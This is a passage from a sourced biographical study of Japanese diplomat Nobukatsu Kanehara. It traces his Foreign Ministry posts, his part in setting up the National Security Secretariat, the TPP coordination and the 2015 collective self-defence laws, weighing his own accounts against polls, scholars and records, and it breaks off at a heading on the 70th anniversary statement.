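# Nobukatsu Kanehara: career in Japan's Foreign Ministry and National Security Secretariat, and work since 2019

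## Education and Foreign Ministry career, 1981–2012

Nobukatsu Kanehara (兼原信克, born 1959) is a retired Japanese diplomat. After thirty-one years in the diplomatic service, he served Prime Minister Shinzo Abe from 2012 to 2019 as Assistant Chief Cabinet Secretary, the civil servant who coordinates foreign affairs across the government. For most of that time he was also one of the first deputy heads of the National Security Secretariat, a staff that Abe's government created to support its decisions on diplomacy and defence. During those years Japan reorganised the institutions that make its security policy and changed the law on when its armed forces may fight. Officials of Kanehara's rank do much of the drafting and bargaining behind such changes, usually out of public view. Kanehara has spoken and written about this work at length since he retired, so his career is a useful way to study it.

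### The ministry and the prime minister's staff

The Ministry of Foreign Affairs (MOFA) runs Japan's diplomacy from its headquarters in Tokyo and from embassies and missions abroad. It has regional bureaus and functional bureaus, which cover subjects such as economic relations or international law. The Foreign Policy Bureau, a functional bureau, coordinates the others and handles security policy and United Nations affairs. Each bureau contains several divisions. A successful official heads a division, then becomes a deputy director-general and may later become the director-general of a bureau. The highest career official is the administrative vice-minister.

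Japanese diplomats are expected to alternate between Tokyo and posts abroad, which Takemoto treats as the standard career model in *戦後日本における外務官僚のキャリアパス* ("Career paths of foreign ministry officials in postwar Japan"). From the testimony of former diplomats and earlier research, Takemoto infers that senior officials at headquarters have the final say on policy. Ambassadors send their opinions to Tokyo, and some observers hold that an ambassador's view can count for as much as the vice-minister's. If Takemoto is right, Kanehara's jobs in Tokyo are better evidence of his influence on policy than his overseas titles are.

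The Cabinet Secretariat is separate from the ministries and serves the prime minister and the chief cabinet secretary, who is the prime minister's closest ministerial aide and the government's spokesman. In *安倍長期政権の世界史的遺産* ("The world-historical legacy of the long Abe administration"), an interview with the journal *Gaiko*, Kanehara (2020) says that until the 1990s the office mostly scheduled ministers' meetings and had almost no say in policy. He says a revision of the Cabinet Law, which he places under Prime Minister Yoshiro Mori (2000–2001), gave it authority to plan and coordinate major policies. Its staff then grew.

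Three assistant chief cabinet secretaries work there under a deputy chief cabinet secretary who is a career official. One handles domestic affairs, one foreign affairs, and one security and crisis management. Kanehara compares their work to factorising, because they split what the prime minister wants into tasks that ministries can carry out. When a ministry's draft falls short, they send it back. He thinks that without them, the prime minister's office would be cut off from the bureaucracy, and ministries would settle matters privately with sympathetic members of the ruling party. Kanehara is describing his own former job favourably, but he does explain why the post matters more than its title suggests.

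The National Security Council (NSC) and its staff, the National Security Secretariat (NSS), did not exist in their present form while Kanehara was at MOFA. The NSC was set up in December 2013. The prime minister chairs it, and its members are the ministers who decide foreign and defence policy. The NSS was set up in January 2014 as part of the Cabinet Secretariat and draws its staff largely from the foreign and defence ministries and the police.

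### Education and an undated record

Kanehara was born in Yamaguchi Prefecture, in western Japan. He graduated from the University of Tokyo's Faculty of Law in 1981 and joined MOFA the same year. Early in his service he studied at the École nationale d'administration, then France's training school for senior civil servants, according to *Nobukatsu Kanehara*, a profile by The Asia Group, a consultancy he advises. The profile also describes him as proficient in French and English.

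Kanehara's published biographies list his posts before December 2012 without dates, and the posts they include vary. The Asia Group gives the longest list. *Nobukatsu Kanehara*, from the National Bureau of Asian Research (NBR), an American research institute, has most of the same posts. Shorter versions appear in the Sasakawa Peace Foundation's *Nobukatsu Kanehara*, from the Tokyo foundation he later joined as an executive, and in Perry World House's *Nobukatsu Kanehara*, from a University of Pennsylvania centre that gave him a fellowship. Only *Nobukatsu Kanehara*, from the Institute for Security and Development Policy (ISDP) in Stockholm, names the mission to the European Union. Two brief notes, Nippon.com's *Kanehara Nobukatsu* and one printed with the *Gaiko* interview, confirm the outline.

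These sources are weaker confirmation than their number suggests. Three of them contain nearly the same sentence, that his cabinet role "built on a distinguished career at the Ministry of Foreign Affairs", and the posts appear in much the same order. They probably come from one text, so where they agree, they may only be repeating one statement. Where a post is missing, it is most likely because somebody shortened the list.

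| Post before December 2012 | Who lists it | What can be dated |
|---|---|---|
| Mission to the European Union | ISDP | Nothing |
| Mission to the United Nations | The Asia Group, NBR, ISDP | Nothing |
| Head of the Japan-U.S. Security Treaty Division | The Asia Group | Nothing |
| Minister at the embassy in Washington | The Asia Group, NBR, Sasakawa Peace Foundation, Perry World House | Nothing |
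| Head of the Foreign Policy Bureau's general affairs division | Kanehara interview note, The Asia Group | Outside August 2003 to August 2004 |
| Deputy director-general for Russia and Eastern Europe | The Asia Group, NBR | Nothing |
| Ambassador for the UN and human rights | The Asia Group, NBR, Sasakawa Peace Foundation, Perry World House | Nothing |
| Deputy director-general, Foreign Policy Bureau | The same four | Nothing |
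| Deputy chief of mission in Seoul | The same four and, as "minister", the Kanehara interview note | In post in early August 2011 |
| Deputy director, Cabinet Intelligence and Research Office | The same four | Nothing |
| Director-general, International Legal Affairs Bureau | The same four, the Kanehara interview note, *Kanehara Nobukatsu* | Between August 2011 and December 2012 |

### The American alliance

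The Japan-U.S. Security Treaty Division, part of MOFA's North American Affairs Bureau, handles the 1960 treaty under which the United States undertakes to help defend Japan and Japan provides bases for American forces. Its head deals constantly with American officials and Japan's defence ministry on matters from war planning to the conduct of troops. It is about the most relevant division in the ministry for someone who would later work on the use of force alongside the United States. Unfortunately, only The Asia Group mentions Kanehara's job there.

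The posting to Washington is better documented. Sasakawa Peace Foundation and Perry World House both identify Kanehara as the embassy's political minister, a rank just below the ambassador and the deputy chief of mission. The political minister runs the embassy's political section, follows American foreign and defence policy, reports on it to Tokyo, and presses Japan's case with officials and congressional staff. No negotiation or crisis from either job can be tied to Kanehara by name, but it is fair to say that he had experience of the alliance from both capitals.

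### Coordination, Russia and the United Nations

At the Foreign Policy Bureau, Kanehara headed the general affairs division, which appears to be what The Asia Group calls the Policy Coordination Division. When bureaus disagree, such as those for North America and Asia, this division has to produce a single ministry position, and it needs a working knowledge of nearly everything the ministry does. An assistant chief cabinet secretary does similar coordinating work between ministries.

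Kanehara's contemporary Koji Tomita graduated from the same faculty in March 1981 and joined the ministry that April. Tomita headed the general affairs division from August 2003 to August 2004, according to the Embassy of Japan in Korea's *略歴*, an official summary of his career, so Kanehara's term came before or after that. Tomita's career followed a typical course. He first headed a division in 1999, eighteen years after joining, and then worked in Seoul, London, Tokyo and Washington before becoming director-general for North America in June 2013. Kanehara was in charge of a bureau at least six months sooner, which was quick for the class of 1981.

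He later returned to the Foreign Policy Bureau, or stayed on in it, as deputy director-general. He also held the title of ambassador in charge of the United Nations and human rights, who is based at headquarters rather than an embassy and speaks for Japan at international meetings on those subjects. The bureau's divisions cover both fields, so the two titles may have gone together, but his biographers do not say whether they did. He also served as minister at Japan's permanent mission to the UN.

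In the European Affairs Bureau, Kanehara was the deputy director-general responsible for Russia and Eastern Europe. Japan and Russia have never signed a peace treaty ending the Second World War because both claim islands north of Hokkaido that Soviet forces occupied in 1945. That dispute is central to the portfolio, but it is unknown which talks he took part in. Details of his service at Japan's mission to the European Union, including his rank, are also unknown.

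### Seoul, 2011

Kanehara's posting to the embassy in South Korea is the only one before 2012 for which outside reporting describes his work. On 2 August 2011, South Korea's foreign ministry announced that it had summoned him. He was by then deputy chief of mission, the second-ranking Japanese diplomat in the country. The deputy manages the embassy and takes charge when the ambassador is away. Host governments summon the deputy when they want to protest formally without summoning the ambassador.

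The protest concerned islets that Koreans call Dokdo and Japanese call Takeshima. Japan's annual defence report had just claimed them for the seventh year running, according to the agency story in China Daily, *Seoul summons Japan envoy over dispute* (2011). South Korea controls the islets and keeps a small police contingent there to demonstrate its control. That week was unusually tense because, as The Hindu reported in its version of the same story, South Korea had on Monday refused entry to three conservative Japanese members of parliament who landed at a Seoul airport on their way to visit the area. Protesters rallied on Ulleung Island, about 87 kilometres from the islets, on the day of the announcement.

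Such a summons is routine, and neither newspaper reported Kanehara's reply. It is useful mainly because it places him in Seoul on a known date. It also shows the kind of dispute he had to handle there, in which a paragraph written by one ministry in Tokyo caused a diplomatic incident for another.

Nine years later Kanehara argued that quarrels over the past persist between Japan and South Korea because South Korea still has a cold war at home. He attributed this to North Korea's survival and to the left's having emerged from prison only with democratisation in 1987. He said the left attacks conservatives as puppets of Japan, and that many of those who do so give little thought to the effect on diplomacy. He expected generational change to ease the quarrels, as he believed it had eased anti-Americanism in Japan. This Japanese official's reading of Korean politics puts nearly all of the cause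 on the Korean side, and few of the people it describes would accept it.

### Intelligence and international law

Kanehara was deputy director of the Cabinet Intelligence and Research Office, a part of the Cabinet Secretariat that gathers and assesses information for the prime minister. The office tries to combine what the police, the defence ministry and MOFA each know, and a police official customarily leads it. Unlike his Foreign Ministry jobs, this one placed him in the prime minister's own organisation, alongside the police officials who are prominent there. His biographers mention it next to his cabinet posts of 2012–2019, which could make it seem that he held them at the same time. The deputy directorship is more junior, so it very probably came first, but the year cannot be established.

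His last MOFA post was director-general of the International Legal Affairs Bureau, known until 2004 as the Treaties Bureau. The bureau works on the text of treaties and advises the rest of the government on what Japan's existing obligations mean. Its head often has to defend those interpretations in parliament. According to the note printed with the *Gaiko* interview, Kanehara held this job after Seoul and before moving to the prime minister's office. He was still in Seoul in August 2011 and left the ministry in late December 2012, so he must have led the bureau for less than seventeen months.

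His reputation as a treaty lawyer rests on this short tenure, and no particular treaty or legal opinion from it can be traced to him. But the post was directly relevant to his next work. The Charter of the United Nations recognises collective self-defence, the use of force to help another country under attack, as a right of every state. Japanese governments had long accepted that Japan had this right but held that its constitution forbade using it. Kanehara came to the issue with the international law fresh in his mind, but he had not served in the Cabinet Legislation Bureau, which handled the constitutional question.

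In 2011, while still a diplomat, he published *Senryaku Gaiko Genron*, a book on grand strategy for Japan in the twenty-first century. The Asia Group mentions that he taught law students at Waseda University, again without giving a date. France made him a member of the Legion of Honour, but his biographers do not record when or why.

### The call to the prime minister's office

Abe's Liberal Democratic Party won the general election of December 2012, and the new cabinet took office on 26 December. Kanehara remembers that on the day the government began, he was told without warning to go to the prime minister's office. He gives the date as 28 December, so either he was told two days after the cabinet took office or he has the date wrong.

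Kanehara almost certainly replaced Kazuyoshi Umemoto, another career diplomat, although the newspaper report on Umemoto's next post did not name a successor. Umemoto had been an assistant chief cabinet secretary for only about a month when the change of government ended his term, according to The Japan Times' *Umemoto named new U.N. envoy* (2013). He was 61 and had already served as ambassador to Switzerland, while Kanehara was seven or eight years younger and had never headed an embassy. Of Kanehara's two counterparts, Toyonari Sasaki came from the finance ministry and handled domestic affairs, and Nobushige Takamizawa came from the defence ministry and handled security.

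## Setting up and running the National Security Secretariat, 2012–2019

Kanehara became Assistant Chief Cabinet Secretary for foreign affairs under Abe, who had already been prime minister in 2006–2007. Abe's deputy, Taro Aso, had also held the job, and many of their private secretaries had returned. Kanehara thinks this experience explains the pace of the first months. He compares the government to a jet climbing steeply through turbulence, and remembers colleagues wondering when it would go into a spin. Abe wanted to finish what he had left undone in 2007, starting with a National Security Council in foreign and security policy.

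Kanehara remembers Sasaki and Takamizawa as his counterparts from the start, but he is probably wrong about Takamizawa. The title page of Takamizawa's *緊迫化する東アジア情勢と地域の課題* ("Rising tension in East Asia and the region's problems") shows that he was still head of the defence ministry's research institute when he gave a seminar on 10 May 2013. ISIC Japan's biography of Takamizawa dates his service in the Cabinet Secretariat from 2013 to 2016, so someone else must have handled security when the government began.

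### From council to secretariat

Japan already had a ministerial council on defence, which dated from the 1950s and had been called the Security Council since 1986. It was meant to make civilian ministers deliberate before the government adopted a defence plan or sent the armed forces into action. In practice ministers mostly heard reports and approved them, and the meetings were short. Abe's first government drafted a bill for a more active body, but the next prime minister, Yasuo Fukuda, let it lapse.

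Kanehara says the new government wrote its law along the lines of that earlier bill, but this understates how much changed. The fullest account of the differences is *国家安全保障会議―評価と提言* ("The National Security Council: assessment and recommendations"; Oriki and Kaneko, 2015), a review for the PHP Research Institute, a private think tank. Ryoichi Oriki is a former chief of the armed forces' joint staff, and Masashi Kaneko is a researcher at the institute. Both sat on the panel that advised Abe on the council's design, and they acknowledge that this may bias them. Under the first bill, the council's staff would have worked outside the Cabinet Secretariat and so without its authority to coordinate ministries. Abe's advisers at the time had planned for a staff of ten to twenty, and ministries that feared losing power reportedly resisted anything stronger. The 2013 law put the staff inside the Cabinet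 Secretariat, where it started with 67 people.

A hostage crisis in Algeria in January 2013, with Japanese citizens among the captives, made the plan more urgent. The cabinet approved the bill in June, and the Diet, Japan's parliament, passed it on 27 November, according to *Japan Launches Its Own National Security Council*. The main opposition party voted in favour. The NSC began work on 4 December 2013 and the NSS opened on 7 January 2014.

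Kanehara's biographies disagree on when he became deputy head of the NSS. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation gives 2013, while the note printed with his interview gives 2014. The later date is better because the NSS had no deputies before it opened in 2014. The earlier date probably comes from treating the council and its staff as a single institution founded in December 2013.

Kanehara was doing some of the work before he had the title. In September 2013, before the Diet had debated the NSC bill, Abe ordered the drafting of Japan's first National Security Strategy. A panel of outside experts discussed the outline, while Kanehara, Takamizawa and their staffs drafted the document. The NSC and the cabinet adopted it on 17 December. It set out Japan's national interests, the threats to them, and the diplomatic and defence measures that would follow. Governments had previously put such principles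 in a plan that dealt mostly with defence.

Oriki and Kaneko welcome the strategy but think too little preparation went into it. No one had combined the ministries' separate assessments into a single assessment of the risks to Japan, and they doubt that the text was specific enough to constrain what ministries did. They think the NSS could have coordinated the work more firmly if it had existed in time. The strategy is one of the few products of these years that someone other than Kanehara links to him by name.

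### Yachi and his deputies

Shotaro Yachi ran the NSS from its opening until September 2019. He was a former administrative vice-minister of MOFA and had once held Kanehara's post in the Cabinet Secretariat. He moderated the ministers' meetings, advised Abe personally and dealt with his counterparts abroad, such as Susan Rice in the White House and Nikolai Patrushev in Moscow. He also took on special assignments, including a trip to China to prepare for a summit.

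By law, the prime minister chooses the two deputies from among the assistant chief cabinet secretaries, and they keep their existing jobs. Takamizawa therefore connected the NSS with the office that handles disasters and other emergencies. He also directed the government's cybersecurity centre. Kanehara connected the NSS with the prime minister's foreign affairs staff, whose work also covered climate change, economic negotiations and cultural exchange. He was also involved in disputes about history, notably the government's review of how Japan had drafted the Kono statement, its 1993 apology to the "comfort women" of its wartime military brothels.

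The deputies had too many other duties to always stand in for Yachi. Oriki and Kaneko recommended reconsidering the double appointments and promoting an official below the deputies to act in his place. Kanehara may therefore have had less day-to-day command of the NSS than his title suggests.

The staff worked in six teams. One covered Japan's Western and Asian partners, one covered Northeast Asia and Russia, and one covered the rest of the world. The other three handled coordination, long-term strategy and contact with the intelligence agencies. Ministries lent most of the staff, and the government created only about ten new posts. By October 2015, more than thirty of the roughly seventy staff came from the defence ministry, including some serving officers, and more than twenty came from MOFA. Staff from different ministries shared a large open office.

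Most of their effort went into a meeting of the prime minister, the chief cabinet secretary and the foreign and defence ministers, which Aso also attended. It met about every two weeks for forty minutes to an hour. Division heads began preparing a topic a month or two ahead. Yachi, both deputies and senior officials from MOFA, the defence ministry and the joint staff then reviewed the papers. At the meeting, officials gave briefings, the ministers talked, and Abe set the direction. The four ministers met fifty times in the NSC's first two years, compared with eight meetings of the old Security Council in 2012.

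A larger group of nine ministers continued the old council's formal deliberations on defence plans and military deployments. The law also provides for an emergency meeting, which no prime minister had called by November 2015.

### Civilian control and official secrets

Kanehara has a historical reason for wanting the NSC. Japan's prewar constitution gave the emperor supreme command of the army and navy, and military leaders used this to keep the cabinet out of their operations. Kanehara blames the military's independence for the seizure of Manchuria in 1931. He concluded that the prime minister needed a strong institution to bring diplomacy and military affairs together, and he calls the NSC the keystone of civilian control.

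The older councils served civilian control by slowing decisions down. Kanehara is more concerned that a prime minister be able to direct the military at all, which requires staff, information and practice. In 2006 Abe also wanted a body through which his office could hold regular talks with the White House. By 2013 his government could also cite China's military build-up and North Korea's missiles. Another problem was rivalry between ministries, which Hosoya (2014) calls notorious in *The Role of Japan's National Security Council*. He describes the NSC as a "control tower" for the whole government.

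In December 2013 the Diet also passed a law on specially designated secrets. It allows ministers to classify information about defence, diplomacy, espionage and terrorism, and an official who leaks it can go to prison for up to ten years. Kanehara maintains that only this law allowed Japan to share intelligence with the "Five Eyes", the partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The claim is plausible, because allies hesitate to share secrets with a government that cannot protect them, but he gives no example of information that Japan received because of the law.

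Oriki and Kaneko report a different benefit, which is that Japanese ministries found it easier to exchange secrets with one another. They give the NSC more of the credit for this, because the intelligence agencies had a reason to send it their material once ministers were making real decisions there.

The Japan Federation of Bar Associations, journalists and many academics strongly opposed the law. They argued that its categories were broad enough to hide embarrassing information, that reporters who pressed officials for answers might face prosecution, and that nobody independent of the government would check what it classified. The government replied that the law itself requires respect for press freedom. In October 2014 the nine ministers took up common standards for classifying and releasing information and for vetting staff. Both houses of the Diet set up panels to examine classifications,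 but the panels can only recommend that the government lift a classification. These measures make arbitrary secrecy less likely but fall short of the independent check the critics wanted. Kanehara did not address the objections in his interview.

Secrecy also limits what outsiders can learn about his work. The government publishes the topics of NSC meetings, often in vague terms such as "the situation in East Asia", and can classify the conclusions. Judgements of the NSC's early years therefore rely heavily on people who took part.

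### The trade talks

Kanehara's best example of how officials turned a prime minister's wishes into tasks for ministries comes from outside the NSS. It is the Trans-Pacific Partnership (TPP), a trade agreement among Pacific countries that then included the United States. Kanehara says that in trade talks Japan always asked its partners to open their car markets, and they asked Japan to open its market for farm products. Their demand caused far more trouble, because the government had to win over farmers and the ruling-party politicians who represented them, so he regards trade negotiation as largely a domestic problem.

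Abe announced on 15 March 2013 that Japan would join the Trans-Pacific Partnership (TPP) talks (Miura 2015, *日本のTPP参加決定過程*, "How Japan decided to join the TPP"). A week later he met the ministers concerned and asked them for a strong, united negotiating team. They agreed to set up a headquarters under Akira Amari, the minister for economic revitalisation, with two senior officials to assist him, according to the Cabinet Secretariat's summary of the meeting.

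Under the prime minister's rules of 5 April 2013, the chief negotiator led the delegation and prepared its position for each round with the ministries. The domestic coordinator settled important disagreements between ministries, oversaw the government's dealings with the Diet and kept the public informed. Sasaki, Kanehara's counterpart for domestic affairs, became the first domestic coordinator. According to Kanehara, the agriculture and finance ministries and the ruling party's farm group were consulted before the prime minister's office set a single position for the negotiators. He credits Abe's government with inventing this method. He says the same headquarters later helped with agreements with the European Union and the United States, and he expected it to become something like the Office of the United States Trade Representative.

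Kanehara probably had a supervisory role. A cabinet decision of the same day gave his post, like Sasaki's, a seat on the steering group of officials below the ministers. Having a separate chief negotiator spared the assistant chief cabinet secretary for foreign affairs a good deal of work.

The government set up the headquarters in April 2013, not in 2015 as Kanehara says. The Liberal Democratic Party's *外交・経済連携本部・TPP対策委員会合同会議次第* (2013), the agenda of a party meeting on 10 October that year, already lists Sasaki as domestic coordinator. Kanehara may have been thinking of a cabinet decision of 9 October 2015, which created another headquarters, made up of the whole cabinet, to plan how Japan would implement the agreement. The mistake does not damage his argument about method, but he also seems to have misremembered the dates of the cabinet's first day and Takamizawa's arrival, so his dates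 need checking.

### Power over appointments

The same concentration of authority drew criticism. In 2014 the government created the Cabinet Bureau of Personnel Affairs, which gave the prime minister's office more control over senior appointments in every ministry. Critics said officials whose careers depended on that office began to practise *sontaku*, or acting on a superior's unspoken wishes.

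When his interviewer raised this charge, Kanehara answered that leadership from the top is normal in Western democracies. He said the prime minister's office is the bureaucracy's superior and naturally leads it, including through appointments. He added that the relationship is more complicated than critics suppose. Even an excellent prime minister, he said, needs three or four years to learn to use such a large government, so leading this way is hard without a long time in office.

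The record supports him on the last point. Reforms since the 1990s had already strengthened the prime minister's office, yet from 2006 to 2012 Japan changed prime minister about once a year. Two governments in that period planned a body like the NSC, but neither created it. His defence of appointments is weaker. Most critics accept that elected leaders may choose senior officials, but they worry that officials will stop giving unwelcome advice, and he does not say what would prevent that.

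Oriki and Kaneko, otherwise sympathetic to central direction, saw related dangers in 2015. They wanted politics kept out of appointments below the top of the NSS. They also warned that policy staff might ignore or distort intelligence that did not suit the government's line, although they had found no sign of this at that point. They noted that a system able to carry out large decisions forcefully will also make a bad decision more harmful.

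### How well the NSS worked

Kanehara presents the NSS as a success that still needs practice, and the PHP review mostly supports this view. Officials told Oriki and Kaneko that ministries understood one another better and reached agreement more easily than before the NSS, when officials had sometimes not known whom to call in another ministry.

Officials most often cited the case of Russia's annexation of Crimea in 2014. Japan wanted to stand with the other members of the G7 group of rich democracies, but Abe also hoped to negotiate with Vladimir Putin over the disputed islands north of Hokkaido. The four ministers discussed Ukraine on 17 March. The next day Japan suspended talks on easing visa rules and froze negotiations on three agreements with Russia. It tightened sanctions as the G7 did, usually by slightly less, and the ministers generally met shortly before each major step. The NSS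 teams for Europe and Russia coordinated the ministries' work. This was a fairly clear case of the NSC settling a conflict between two foreign policy aims, but the NSS had no one from the finance ministry at the time, and its staff felt the lack of expertise in international finance.

Other weaknesses lasted longer. Urgent business crowded out long-term planning, and drafting the 2015 security laws occupied most of the strategy team. Oriki and Kaneko were also unsure who would do what if Japan came under attack. In ordinary crises, including the killing of two Japanese hostages in Syria in early 2015, the emergency office had handled the response while the NSC considered the wider consequences, but a war would involve both at once. Oriki and Kaneko urged officials to rehearse for war, and then to bring the prime minister and other ministers into the exercises as soon as possible.

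Kanehara remained deputy head of the NSS until he retired from government in 2019. His biographies do not give the month. Shigeru Kitamura, who came from the police, succeeded Yachi that September. Kanehara thought the next task was to merge the habits of diplomats, defence officials and police into a common culture.

In 2020 he said it would take another four or five years to learn to use the new system well, and that civilian control in wartime was the biggest open question. Once the government ordered the armed forces to defend the country, he expected them to move like water released into a deep valley. The prime minister would have to command them while also keeping diplomacy, civil protection, public finance, transport and communications going. No Japanese government had done this since the Second World War. He put the country's progress at the fourth of ten stages, a scale Japanese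 climbers use for mountains.

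## The 2015 security laws and the 70th anniversary statement

Until 2014, a Japanese prime minister could order the armed forces into combat only if Japan itself came under attack. Abe had wanted to change this since at least 2006, when he wrote of "homework" left over from the cabinet of his grandfather Nobusuke Kishi, prime minister from 1957 to 1960. Pugliese, in *Kantei diplomacy?*, takes this to mean revising the constitution, or at least reinterpreting it to allow collective self-defence and a more equal alliance with the United States. Abe therefore already had this aim when Kanehara joined his staff in 2012. Kanehara worked on it as an official and has defended it since he retired.

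### The ban and the 2014 decision

Article 9 of the constitution renounces war, and its second paragraph bars Japan from keeping land, sea or air forces. Postwar governments justified the Self-Defense Forces by arguing that no constitution could oblige a country to let its people be destroyed, so Japan could use the minimum force needed to repel an attack. In papers for the Diet in 1972 and 1981, they said that defending another country went beyond that minimum, so Japan could not use its right of collective self-defence. The Cabinet Legislation Bureau held this view for four decades.

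In *A Look at Abe Shinzō's Legacy in Japanese Security Policy*, Kanehara blames Article 9's second paragraph on a shortsighted decision by the American occupation. He attributes the ban to the party politics of the Cold War, when the Socialists wanted unarmed neutrality, but does not mention that Liberal Democratic governments wrote both Diet papers. He is more persuasive on the 1990s, when North Korea's nuclear programme raised fears of a second Korean war. A 1999 law let Japan supply American forces in such a war, but Japan still could not fight beside them unless it also came under attack.

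In August 2013 Abe appointed the diplomat Ichiro Komatsu to head the Cabinet Legislation Bureau, a post that normally went to the bureau's deputy head. Komatsu had earlier run the same MOFA legal bureau as Kanehara. Abe also revived a private advisory panel, which on 15 May 2014 recommended lifting the ban on collective self-defence. Only one of its fourteen members was a constitutional scholar, and he already thought collective self-defence was lawful. *安保法制懇報告書でみる「集団的自衛権」の危うさ* (2014), a critique of the panel's report, quotes its deputy chairman, Shinichi Kitaoka, asking what use it would be to include people who disagreed with him.

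The Liberal Democrats then negotiated with Komeito, their smaller coalition partner, which has many pacifist voters. On 1 July 2014 the NSC and the cabinet adopted a decision that allowed Japan to use force under three conditions:

- An armed attack takes place against Japan, or against a country with close ties to Japan, and in the second case it threatens Japan's survival and poses a clear danger of overturning its people's rights to life, liberty and the pursuit of happiness.
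- Japan has no other suitable way to repel the attack and protect its people.
- Japan uses no more force than necessary.

The decision also dealt with lesser incidents, such as armed men landing on a remote island with no police nearby. The cabinet promised to speed up orders to the armed forces in such cases but did not promise them any new right to fight.

### What the laws changed

The government sent its bills to the Diet on 15 May 2015. The lower house passed them on 16 July and the upper house on 19 September, and the laws took effect in March 2016. One of them amended ten existing laws. It added the new ground for using force to the law on the Self-Defense Forces, under the name "survival-threatening situation", and required the Diet's approval, in advance unless the emergency leaves no time for it.

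Much of the rest concerned support for other countries' forces. The 1999 law had covered only "areas surrounding Japan". The new version dropped that phrase and extended to forces other than American ones. A new law let Japan supply multinational forces backed by the United Nations instead of passing special legislation each time, as it had for Afghanistan and Iraq. Japanese peacekeepers could now rescue aid workers under attack, and Japanese forces could guard American ships and aircraft in peacetime.

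Kanehara argues that these changes greatly strengthened the alliance's deterrence, because the two militaries can act together when a regional war endangers Japan but has not yet reached its main islands. That is reasonable as a claim about planning, but he goes too far when he adds that in theory the two countries now share equal responsibility for defending the North Pacific. Japan may fight for the United States only if Japan's own survival is at stake, while the American commitment to defend Japan has no such condition.

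Academics disagree about how much changed. Christopher Hughes, whom Johnson quotes in *On security and diplomacy, Abe's legacy to be felt*, thinks Abe "accelerated and consolidated a radical trajectory". Pugliese cites Paul Midford as stressing continuity.

### Kanehara's part in the laws

The NSS prepared the 2014 decision and drafted the laws, so Kanehara, as a deputy head, was one of the senior officials responsible for both. There is no record of which provisions he wrote, argued for or failed to get adopted.

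One applicant asked the government to disclose the exchanges between the NSS and the Cabinet Legislation Bureau before the 2014 decision. The NSS identified 221 documents, including prepared answers for the Diet, and withheld parts of them. The government's disclosure review board upheld the withholding in July 2017. In response to a request for MOFA's papers on the talks between the ruling parties, the ministry found 46 documents. The applicant argued that the government must have given the politicians briefing papers and that these were missing, but the board accepted the ministry's search in January 2018. Applicants were still contesting the file on the 2014 decision in July 2026, when the board issued another ruling.

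In his 2020 interview, Kanehara remembers Komeito making one tough demand after another and calls the talks fruitful, but he does not describe what he did in them. One of Komeito's gains was a stricter condition for using force in the 2014 decision. An early draft by the Liberal Democrats' negotiator, Masahiko Komura, would have allowed force when there was a "fear" that people's rights would be overturned, and Komeito had this changed to a "clear danger". Kamikubo's *「安全保障法制」の政策立案過程* ("How the security legislation was made") treats Komeito's growing realism about defence as a main reason the laws were possible. Kamikubo argues that Japan's security policy has advanced when the ruling and opposition parties were closely matched in the Diet, whereas the usual view is that it advances when the Liberal Democrats hold a secure majority.

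### The constitutional dispute

On 4 June 2015 three constitutional scholars testified to a lower-house commission, and each called the bill unconstitutional. The ruling Liberal Democrats had invited one of them, Yasuo Hasebe. He argued that the government could not justify collective self-defence with its earlier reasoning, which depended on an attack on Japan, and that the new reading left it unclear what the armed forces could do. Setsu Kobayashi argued that Article 9 gives Japan neither an army nor legal authority to fight abroad, so Japan could not go to war to help a friendly country. Eiji Sasada thought the old interpretation had already stretched the text to its limit.

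Supporters answered that the facts had changed but the principle had not. If an attack on another country could now endanger Japanese lives as gravely as an attack on Japan, they argued, the reasoning of 1972 covered both. Kitagawa, then deputy leader of Komeito, made the party's case in *Limited Exercise of Collective Self-Defense Is Not Unconstitutional*. Hirayama of the University of Tsukuba went further in *集団的自衛権を巡る憲法論争の再検討* ("Reconsidering the constitutional dispute over collective self-defence", 2015), arguing that the 2014 decision merely confirmed the government's older statements. But the 1972 paper applied this reasoning to collective self-defence and concluded that the constitution forbade it.

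The government also relied on the Supreme Court's 1959 ruling in the Sunagawa case, which was about American bases. The ruling recognised Japan's right to defend itself, but Kanehara cites it only as support for individual self-defence, so as he describes it, the ruling does little to strengthen the government's argument.

Few constitutional scholars were persuaded. The Japan Lawyers Association for Freedom, a left-wing group, wrote in a campaigning document that August that nearly all of them thought the bill unconstitutional. In an Asahi Shimbun survey, 104 of the 122 scholars who replied called the bill unconstitutional and two called it constitutional. Courts have dismissed a series of citizens' lawsuits over the laws, usually without ruling on whether they were constitutional, although the Sendai High Court held in 2023 that they were not clearly unconstitutional.

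Other critics worried about how far a government could stretch the conditions. The Japan Civil Liberties Union warned that if a Middle Eastern country attacked an American base and Japan joined the fight, that country would see Japan as having struck first and could retaliate. The union was describing collective self-defence in general, and under the 2014 conditions Japan could join only if the attack also threatened its own survival. But Abe's own example was clearing mines from the Strait of Hormuz, and days before the final vote he admitted that he had no such case in view. The opposition Ishin party, in its counterproposal to the laws, called the definition too vague. It wanted to limit Japan to protecting forces already operating near Japan for its defence, and only if the attack on them created a clear danger of an attack on Japan. The vagueness still mattered in November 2025, when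 Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi told the Diet that a Chinese use of force against Taiwan could be a survival-threatening situation, and China demanded a retraction.

### Whether the country was split

Kanehara rejects the common view that the laws split the country. He thinks most people understood that Japan's surroundings had changed and that it needed a realistic response, while some reflexively oppose anything to do with the alliance or the armed forces. He says the turning point came on 4 June, when the opposition parties moved to total resistance and part of the press joined them. After that, in his view, the government could only choose when to push the bills through.

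Polls from that summer contradict the first claim. Kyodo News found 48% against the bills in May and 59% in June. After the laws passed in September, three polls found majorities against them. Kyodo found 53% against and 34% in favour. The Asahi Shimbun, which opposed the laws, found 51% against and 30% in favour. The Yomiuri Shimbun, which supported them, found that 58% disapproved of their passage and 31% approved.

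The wording of poll questions helps Kanehara's case a little. In a May 2014 Yomiuri poll, 63% said Japan should be able to use collective self-defence to the minimum necessary extent, and another 8% wanted it without that limit. People could accept the idea in principle but dislike the bill, the government's handling of it, or both.

He is partly right about 4 June, since opposition in the Kyodo poll rose eleven points around the time of the hearing. But opposition already well exceeded support in May, and the Democratic Party had decided in April to oppose the form of collective self-defence Abe was pursuing.

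Kanehara also says that quite a few younger and mid-ranking Democrats privately saw the need for the laws. Sumio Mabuchi, a Democratic member of parliament, said something close to this publicly in a July 2015 paper. He did not deny that Japan's security had worsened, but objected that the government had conflated whether a change was needed with whether the constitution permitted it, and had packed its panel with people who cared only about the first question. Unlike Mabuchi, Kanehara treats agreement on the need for change as if it settled the matter.

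Kanehara cites the cabinet's soon-recovered approval rating as further evidence that the time was right. The rating did rise in Kyodo's polls, from 39% in September to 45% in October, but voters may have cared more about other things.

### The 70th anniversary statement

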